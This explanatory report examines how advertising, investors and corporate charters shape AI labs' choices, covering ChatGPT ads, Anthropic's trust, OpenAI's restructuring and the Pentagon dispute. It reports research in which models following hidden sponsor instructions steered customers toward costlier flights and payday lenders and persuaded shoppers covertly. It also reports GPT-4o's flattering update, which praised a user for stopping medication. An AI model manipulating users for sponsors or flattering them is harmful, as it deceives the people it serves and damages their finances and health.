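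Advertising supplied nearly all of Meta's revenue throughout, so it can't by itself explain both policies. Google also earned most of its revenue from advertising, but it kept its most capable models closed and published smaller ones. Advertising income meant Meta could afford to give away an expensive model, but whether it did so depended on its position against competitors, its view of the risks and what Mark Zuckerberg wanted.

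### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI, a dedicated lab, began selling ads in 2026. About two years earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort", according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. In December 2025 the company had postponed the ads so staff could focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*.

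OpenAI announced its rules for ads in ChatGPT on January 16, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It planned to test ads with adults in the United States who used the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. Ads would appear below the answer with a clear label, and never near conversations about health, mental health or politics. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. It also said that it did "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

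These promises most clearly restrict T and A in the revenue formula. They leave OpenAI free to seek more users, and they restrict P only in part. When the test began on February 9, OpenAI chose ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads, according to OpenAI's *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), the Danish edition of its announcement. Users could turn personalization off. Users on the free plan could also refuse all ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

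Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on pricing and safety policy at OpenAI for two years, resigned the same day. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, Hitzig wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, believing it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them. Hitzig did not object to advertising as such and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules, but thought the revenue would create strong incentives to override those rules later. Facebook had once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and gradually abandoned both.

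Hitzig's first alternative is a surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace paid labor, which would subsidize free access for everyone else. If a company sells ads, an independent board with binding powers could govern its use of conversations, or a cooperative could control the data on users' behalf. Each proposal would take a decision away from the people responsible for revenue. OpenAI's published principles leave those decisions with them, although American regulators can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices.

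In October 2026, OpenAI still described ChatGPT's answers as independent of its ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a separate system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, then looks for matching ads. A language model trained for the purpose also reads the conversation and suggests candidate ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that this model infers what the user wants from several messages and that the system runs an auction among advertisers.

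The separation prevents a slow ad server from delaying an answer and makes it harder for an advertiser to alter one. It would not stop OpenAI from training the answering model in ways that happened to bring in more ad revenue, for example by encouraging conversations about shopping. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, but outsiders would need to see its training targets to rule it out.

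By October more than 100,000 advertisers were using ChatGPT ads, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Some advertising agencies complained in August of poor results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Such complaints put pressure on a company to make its ads more persuasive. Hitzig's prediction can't be tested yet, because ChatGPT has had ads for less than a year and Facebook's promises took years to erode.

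Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, when *Claude is a space to think* promised that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward it for prolonging conversations, although the most useful exchange may be a short one. It also used the promise as marketing, paying for a Super Bowl commercial that mocked ads in chatbots, which PPC Land covered in *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users to support. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing the policy, and said it would explain why if it did.

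Google, the largest seller of ads, said in January 2026 that it had no plans to put them in its Gemini chatbot, while a dedicated lab was preparing to sell ads in its own chatbot. Google could afford to wait because search revenue already covered its costs.

### What happens when a chatbot favors a sponsor?

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to act as assistants on a flight-booking site. Hidden instructions named some airlines as sponsors and encouraged, but did not require, the model to favor them. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or another that cost a little over half as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer type. Eighteen of the 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time.

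| Model | Developer's type at release | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Dedicated lab (xAI) | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | Other (Alibaba) | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | Dedicated lab (OpenAI) | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Ad-funded platform (Google) | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Dedicated lab (Anthropic) | 28% |

The developer's main source of revenue did not predict these results. Google's model protected the customer better than OpenAI's, and dedicated labs made both the best and the worst models in the table.

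Models also treated customers differently. They recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. To separate the customer's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues fitted the equation

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β (c_o − c_s) / w + γ r c_s),

where c_s and c_o are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, w is the customer's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ converts any number into a probability. A high β means that the model avoids expensive flights for people who can't easily afford them, and a high γ means that it responds to the company's commission. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

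In a harsher test, the hidden instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. A customer in financial trouble then asked for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a payday lender in at most 1% of trials, while the nine other models did so at least 60% of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the two OpenAI models in 53.0%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points, while raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% changed it by no more than seven points.

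The replication also shows that the exact percentages depend heavily on how replies are graded. A language model graded the flight recommendations, and three different graders put the rate for the same open-weight replies at 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early attempt, the grader ran out of space before answering, which produced an incorrect rate of 4.7%. For payday loans, Maier and colleagues counted 95.8% of replies from the open-weight models and all 200 from the OpenAI models as promotion. But they identified promotion by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would count too. They checked only 30 replies for this error.

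Users could counter the sponsorship with one sentence. When the customer asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI models. But with that request the customer is telling the model which flight to choose, so it helps only people who already know what they want, and someone desperate for money is unlikely to think of it.

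Both studies tested models that researchers had instructed to favor a sponsor. Neither tested a company's actual ad system, such as ChatGPT's, and OpenAI's rules forbid this favoritism. The results show how models might behave if a company dropped such a rule, or if a business built a sales assistant on someone else's model. Ability benchmarks might not reveal the favoritism, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a chatbot to serve ads lowered its scores on some of them by only about 2%.

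An experiment with real shoppers suggests how much a company could gain by dropping the rule. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of a catalog of e-books as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. The share was only slightly higher, 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, it rose to 61.2%.

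Labeling the sponsored books and warning people in advance reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and few people could tell which books it had promoted. OpenAI says it avoids persuasion, and the practice it describes is closer to the neutral list. In this experiment, persuasion more than doubled sponsored choices compared with the neutral list. But the stakes were low, since most people preferred a $1 bonus to keeping their book. Shoppers might resist more when spending hundreds of dollars.

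Ads can influence an AI assistant even if its developer sells none. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, found that placing sponsored products in the search results reduced how often a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase, from 100% to 63.3%. Anthropic plans to let Claude handle purchases too, so its promise of an ad-free chat window would not by itself protect users from ads that Claude reads on a shop's website.

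### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but barred it from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed a chatbot to make false statements if it acknowledged they were untrue. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

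Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It called the examples involving children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

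Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's desire for people to use its chatbots more. Two of them said Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. These accounts are better evidence of a motive than the rules alone, but the employees are unnamed, and the motive they described was engagement rather than a particular ad sale. The link to advertising became more direct in December 2025, when Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see elsewhere on its apps. But Character.AI, a startup that then relied on investors and subscriptions, also faced lawsuits over its chatbots' relationships with teenagers, so companies can make this kind of product without relying on advertising.

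### Flattery before the ads

OpenAI provides a clearer counterexample. On April 25, 2025, nine months before it announced ads, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them to an absurd degree, even praising one who said they had stopped taking prescribed medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because users in a trial seemed to like it. The New York Times later reported that people in the trial were also more likely to return to the new version daily.

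Subscriptions can reward this too. If a fixed share of users pays a monthly fee, revenue grows with the number of users, so a company still gains from attracting people and getting them to return. Time spent is less valuable than it is under advertising, because a subscriber who talks for longer pays the same fee but costs more in computing. Investors may also value a company by its growth in users before it has found a way to charge most of them. Advertising adds a reward for longer use and for influencing what people buy, but a model trained on users' immediate approval can learn to flatter them even if the company sells no ads.

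AI developers and researchers outside the ad-funded platforms also neglect such problems. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched technical documents from seven developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found little attention to addiction or to the loss of skills through overuse of AI. They also found that only ten of about 18,000 papers at leading research conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. They suggest commercial incentives as one cause, along with the difficulty of measuring harm that builds up over many conversations.

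More flattery may not be good business. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to flatter more, in an experiment with 1,500 people. People found the flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this last effect was weak. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in flattery over time. However, the participants wanted help with short economic decisions, and people who regularly turn to a chatbot for company may want something different.

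## How did owners and investors shape the dedicated labs?

The founders of several dedicated labs wanted to keep investors from deciding how to develop a dangerous technology, but they soon needed more money than donors would give. A nonprofit has no owners, so it can't raise money for chips by selling investors shares in its future profits, and it can't pay researchers in shares. OpenAI received around $130 million in donations in its early years. By November 2026, Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. To pay such bills, a lab has to accept investors, a corporate parent or one very rich backer, any of whom may gain influence over what it releases.

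### OpenAI before ChatGPT

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges that donors never paid in full. Its directors could stop any release and had no shareholders to satisfy. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that typically only the directors or a state attorney general can sue to enforce a nonprofit's purpose.

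By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions of dollars for compute. Musk wanted control of a new for-profit company, or a merger with his carmaker, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, controlled by its nonprofit's board. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high matters only after enormous success, and until then investors have the same reason to want growth as in any startup.

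Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and supplied OpenAI's cloud computing. The nonprofit's directors kept the legal power to stop a release, but in practice Microsoft could now halt nearly all of OpenAI's work by withdrawing its servers. Altman once told an interviewer that losing them would in effect paralyze the company's work.

The directors also couldn't stop a release they didn't know about. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed to The New York Times that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI.

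### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A law firm that OpenAI's board later hired concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. The directors were therefore probably not trying to stop a particular release, but the episode tested whether they could enforce an unpopular decision.

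More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Many had a lot of money at stake. *Amoral Drift* reports that outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman came back, employees could sell shares in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Staff may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had barely explained itself.

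The board kept all its legal powers but lost because the people it needed could leave together and had somewhere else to work. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left, and people from business and government replaced them. Microsoft got a nonvoting seat on the new board, though McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that it later gave up the seat.

### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan, because charity law protects a nonprofit's assets and purpose. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

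OpenAI completed the change in October 2025 and ended the caps on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. It received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and halt a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. On paper, the committee's power to stop a release is more explicit than what the 2019 structure provided. But at first, every foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board.

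The restructuring also changed what the foundation gains from OpenAI's success. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, academics who study companies with this structure, compare OpenAI's foundation to those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. In each case, the operating company competes for profit and the foundation spends its share on good causes. OpenAI's foundation has committed $25 billion to work on health, disease and resilience to AI.

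Suppose a safety delay reduced OpenAI's market value by $10 billion. The foundation's 26% stake would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on medical research. The old nonprofit also had a claim on profits, but mostly on those above the investors' caps, which OpenAI was far from reaching. So although the new foundation has more legal power to stop a release, it also has a more immediate financial reason not to.

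### Anthropic's trust and founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation. That status alone does little to restrain a company. *Amoral Drift* points out that the law gives outsiders no right to sue if directors neglect the public, and that courts usually defer to directors' judgment when shareholders sue. Anthropic also sold nonvoting shares to some investors, including FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that invested about $500 million before it collapsed in 2022.

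Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that shareholders would no longer choose most of its directors. The trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It was due to gain the third seat in May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. The trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and hold no shares.

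Before it went public, Anthropic divided its shares into five classes, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes along with the company's own filing:

| Class | Holder | Vote | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
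| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its total, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The founders therefore own about 10% of the company. They control just over half of the general votes, and giving away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged to do, won't reduce that control. If a majority of them can't agree how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

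Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Companies where an outside trust chooses most of the board are much less common.

The trust can't block a model's release directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can elect or remove the directors who supervise management. Before the company went public, they were also entitled to advance notice of some steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

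An empty seat can weaken this power. One of the directors chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. During those months, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, short of the majority it was entitled to choose. If the board split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break the tie.

The trustees' independence is also imperfect, because a trustee with no shares may still hope for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). The four trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz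 thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. On the company's board, the safety and risk committee consisted of a pharmaceutical executive and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, was due to sit on the committee that handles nominations.

Shareholders also have some power over the trust. Eldar and Ørberg note that a large enough supermajority can amend its powers, a provision they regard as meant for extreme circumstances. Certain shareholders can also sue the trustees, according to Anthropic's legal advisers. But *Amoral Drift* doubts that investors would ever sue a trustee for allowing a profitable but unsafe strategy.

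### Investors without votes

Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic through contracts, even though most of their shares carry no votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public documents. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and missed a target, it might lose money it had planned to spend on compute. The contracts also cap Amazon's stake at 12%, but this doesn't limit Amazon's importance as a supplier.

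Broadcom, a chip designer, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for equipment. The debt normally carries interest of 9% a year, which Anthropic adds to what it owes every quarter. If it postponed $1 billion of rent for four years, it would owe

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)^16 ≈ $1.43 billion.

This gives Anthropic more time to pay but requires higher revenue later. The arrangement doesn't let Broadcom order a release, but a director deciding whether to delay one would still have to consider the debt.

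### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and refused to drop them by the February 27 deadline. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

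OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted the language about lawful purposes but said its contract and technical safeguards ruled out similar abuses. Anthropic told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. By April, one federal court had temporarily blocked some of the measures, and another had declined to suspend a related order.

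Eldar and Ørberg argue that legal form helps explain the difference. Under its charter, Anthropic exists to develop AI responsibly, so its board can't easily defend a troubling contract as a source of income. OpenAI can say the contract will earn money for its foundation's charitable work. The argument fits what happened. But both companies are public benefit corporations with a nonprofit body that chooses most or all of the directors, so few people would have confidently predicted the outcome from their charters alone.

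The trust's control of the board was also probably not decisive, because its appointees were not yet a majority when Anthropic refused. The fourth director it chose, Vas Narasimhan, joined only in April 2026. Amodei announced and defended the decision himself, and there is no public sign that the trustees ordered it. A founder with the same views could have refused at an ordinary startup he controlled.

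Legal form probably mattered more in protecting the decision afterwards. Reuters reported in March that some investors were pressing Anthropic to calm the dispute. Amazon and Google could not vote to replace the board. But the refusal also brought publicity, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, so the decision was less costly than the lost contract suggests. Google, an ordinary company, decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested. Employee pressure or a leader's convictions can therefore lead to a similar refusal without a special charter.

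### DeepMind under Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with money from private investors. When they sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million, they got Google to promise an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. In 2025, Google dropped its own public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

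DeepMind's founders spent several years negotiating with Google for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it depended on its parent for nearly all of its money. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts.

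Google let DeepMind spend years on games and protein structures, but it interfered more where the lab had a product. DeepMind had built an app to help British hospitals detect kidney injury, and an independent panel reviewed DeepMind's health work. In 2018 Google announced it would take over the app's team, and the panel ended. Critics objected because DeepMind had promised to keep patients' data separate from Google's.

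ChatGPT led to a bigger change in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and assigned the combined group to build the Gemini models. Google added the Gemini app team to the group in October 2024. Hassabis leads the group and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils, but no outside trust or foundation can overrule Google's management if it wants to release a model. But the merger also gave Hassabis much more influence over Google's products than he would have had at an independent lab, which may have made safety advice harder for the rest of the company to ignore.

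### xAI and DeepSeek

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC later found that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. In March 2025 he merged xAI with his social network, X, and in February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business. Musk controls SpaceX, so the sale changed who pays for xAI more than who makes its decisions.

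Musk's control helped xAI raise money and build one of the world's largest AI data centers within months. X gave it a large supply of recent posts and a place to offer its chatbot, Grok. Musk also makes the final decisions on safety. CNN reported in January 2026 that he had internally resisted restrictions on Grok. Neither xAI nor SpaceX has a separate body comparable to OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Musk had warned about dangerous AI for a decade, so a founder's stated worries do not reliably predict how cautiously his company will behave.

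Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in the same year, with people and chips from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Liang and his associates own the lab, although the fund is often called its parent. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that venture capitalists hesitated to pay for research because they needed a way to sell their shares later. The fund's money let DeepSeek hire young researchers, publish its methods and set very low prices without first convincing such investors.

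DeepSeek also faces pressure from the Chinese government. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems had forced it to return to Nvidia's for training. If the report is right, the government changed DeepSeek's research without owning a share. Liang has more freedom from investors than the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic. The government could stop him from releasing a dangerous model, but no independent body is known to have that power.

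### Does profit defeat a special charter?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments. Their argument starts with a takeover. Someone offers to buy a company that behaves well, planning to make it behave badly and earn more. A shareholder who cares about the harm will still sell if

G > p × M,

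where G is the gain from selling, M is what the shareholder would pay to prevent the harm if the decision were theirs alone, and p is the chance that their shares decide the outcome. Suppose G is $1,000, M is $10,000 and p is one in a million. The moral cost of selling is then only one cent. A company full of decent shareholders can therefore end up with a ruthless owner, and its directors may become ruthless first to avoid a takeover.

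Charters like Anthropic's address this problem by taking votes away from shareholders. *Amoral Drift* argues that this leaves a greater danger, because AI labs also depend on scarce researchers and a few compute suppliers, many of whom are paid partly in shares. These "superstakeholders" gain from profit as shareholders do, but can also cripple the lab by leaving. The chapter's main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board faced pressure from both its employees and Microsoft.

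It suggests giving staff more shares if the lab meets safety goals. But the board would need a reliable measure of safety, and a risk that appears in ten years won't affect shares that staff receive after three. A lab could also borrow from investors who would forgive the debt if it kept its social promises. Few investors want such terms, probably too few to fund a frontier lab.

The drift argument explains much of OpenAI's history, including the end of the profit caps and the decision to sell ads. It also fits xAI, whose special status lasted about a year. It is less able to explain why employees sometimes push for restraint. During the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, although many of them owned shares in Anthropic's competitors. Owning shares gives employees a reason to favor profit, but they may still refuse to do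 work they think is wrong.

Charters can also preserve a power that would otherwise disappear. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in 2025 partly because two attorneys general could object under charity law, which they could not have done if OpenAI had always been an ordinary business. The power of the OpenAI Foundation's committee to halt a release survived for this reason. There is no public case yet of the committee halting a release against management's wishes, which would be the clearest test of that power.

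A charter is most likely to change a decision when the people in charge are uncertain, or when it removes the vote of someone who would have overruled them. It probably can't preserve a decision that would cause most of the staff to leave. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest letting a regulator appoint one or two directors, who would owe their seats to neither the founders nor the existing board. These directors would learn about a dangerous release earlier than outsiders do. The other directors could still outvote them, and governments have their own reasons to want powerful AI quickly, as the Pentagon dispute showed.

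### Did safety-minded founders reduce the risk?

DeepMind's founders worried about dangerous AI before most of the industry did. OpenAI's founders feared what would happen if Google, which had just bought DeepMind, controlled the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another lab, Safe Superintelligence. Each group had reasons to think it would be more careful than existing labs, but it also added a competitor.

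Defenders of these founders argue that someone would have built powerful AI anyway, and that a careful lab at the frontier can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are practical and speak to governments with authority. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That order suggests that Anthropic influenced the other two, although governments were asking companies for such policies at the same time.

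Critics reply that competition makes every lab less careful. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 Interconnects essay, argues that the need for capital pushes new labs to become like the companies their founders left. It suggests that safety researchers might do more good by joining Google, because making a widely used system somewhat safer helps more than building a perfectly safe one that nobody uses. The essay also predicted that labs would have to look normal to traditional investors to raise about $100 billion. Anthropic has since raised more than that with an unusual charter. But Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if that fails. Pursuing such a plan is hard to distinguish from joining the race its founders had hoped to avoid.

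An invented example shows what the two sides would need to measure. Suppose existing labs have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they are first to build some very powerful system, and a new, careful lab has a 5% chance. If the new lab has a 30% chance of being first, the overall risk falls from 10% to

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%.

But if the extra competition makes every lab hurry, and so raises all of these risks by a fifth, the total becomes 10.2%, slightly worse than before. An increase of about 18% would leave the total unchanged. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities, and reasonable guesses can support either side.

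Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is the best-known case of restraint, and it has the same ambiguity. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March. Anthropic's decision may have delayed the chatbot race by several months, but it also let OpenAI, the lab Anthropic's founders had quit, decide when the race would start.

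## Which kinds of organization disclose the most?

Disclosure is what a developer makes public about a model's training, testing, risks and use. Outsiders depend on it to judge how dangerous a model is and whether its developer has been careful. A lab can hold a model back and still share what it has learned, or release one while keeping almost everything about it secret.

### From open papers to withheld details

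University researchers get jobs and grants by publishing, so academic groups have little reason to keep a method secret. Many researchers kept publishing when they moved to companies. In 2018 more than 3,000 people in the field, including company staff, pledged not to write or review for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that planned to charge its readers. OpenAI promised at its founding to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code.

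OpenAI departed from this norm in February 2019, when it described GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest to write fake news and spam. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two master's students at Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, while defenders thought the field needed practice for more dangerous models. OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, which makes the safety reason more believable, although it set up its investor-funded company a month after the announcement.

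OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 and kept the weights, but its paper gave the model's size and the sources of its training data. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the size, hardware, compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for the moment. The Verge added that details of the training data might help copyright holders sue, a reason OpenAI had not given.

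Google DeepMind also became more restrictive about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One employee said DeepMind had blocked one paper that made Gemini look worse than its competitors and another that exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT. These accounts came from unnamed staff, and DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year, but the accounts suggest that an ad-funded platform and a dedicated lab reacted similarly to competition.

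Companies often have both safety and competitive reasons to withhold the same information, so an outsider can't easily tell which reason led to the decision. The other information a company withholds can be a clue. Safety could explain why it withholds a recipe for training a dangerous model, since the recipe could help an attacker, but not why it withholds the amount of water a data center used.

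### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. It lists 100 pieces of information that an AI company could publish about its main model, and gives the company one point for each that it discloses in enough detail. Of the 100, 34 concern the resources that go into the model, such as data, labor and compute; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

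The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company for a report on its practices, and wrote the reports themselves for six companies that didn't supply one. An AI agent helped them search for public information, which people then checked. Companies could contest their scores before publication.

| Company | Type in 2025 | Sells mainly to | Weights of scored model | Who wrote the report | Score |
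|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Other | Businesses | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Other | Businesses | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Dedicated lab | Businesses | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Dedicated lab | Mixed | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Ad-funded platform | Consumers or mixed | Closed | Company | 41 |
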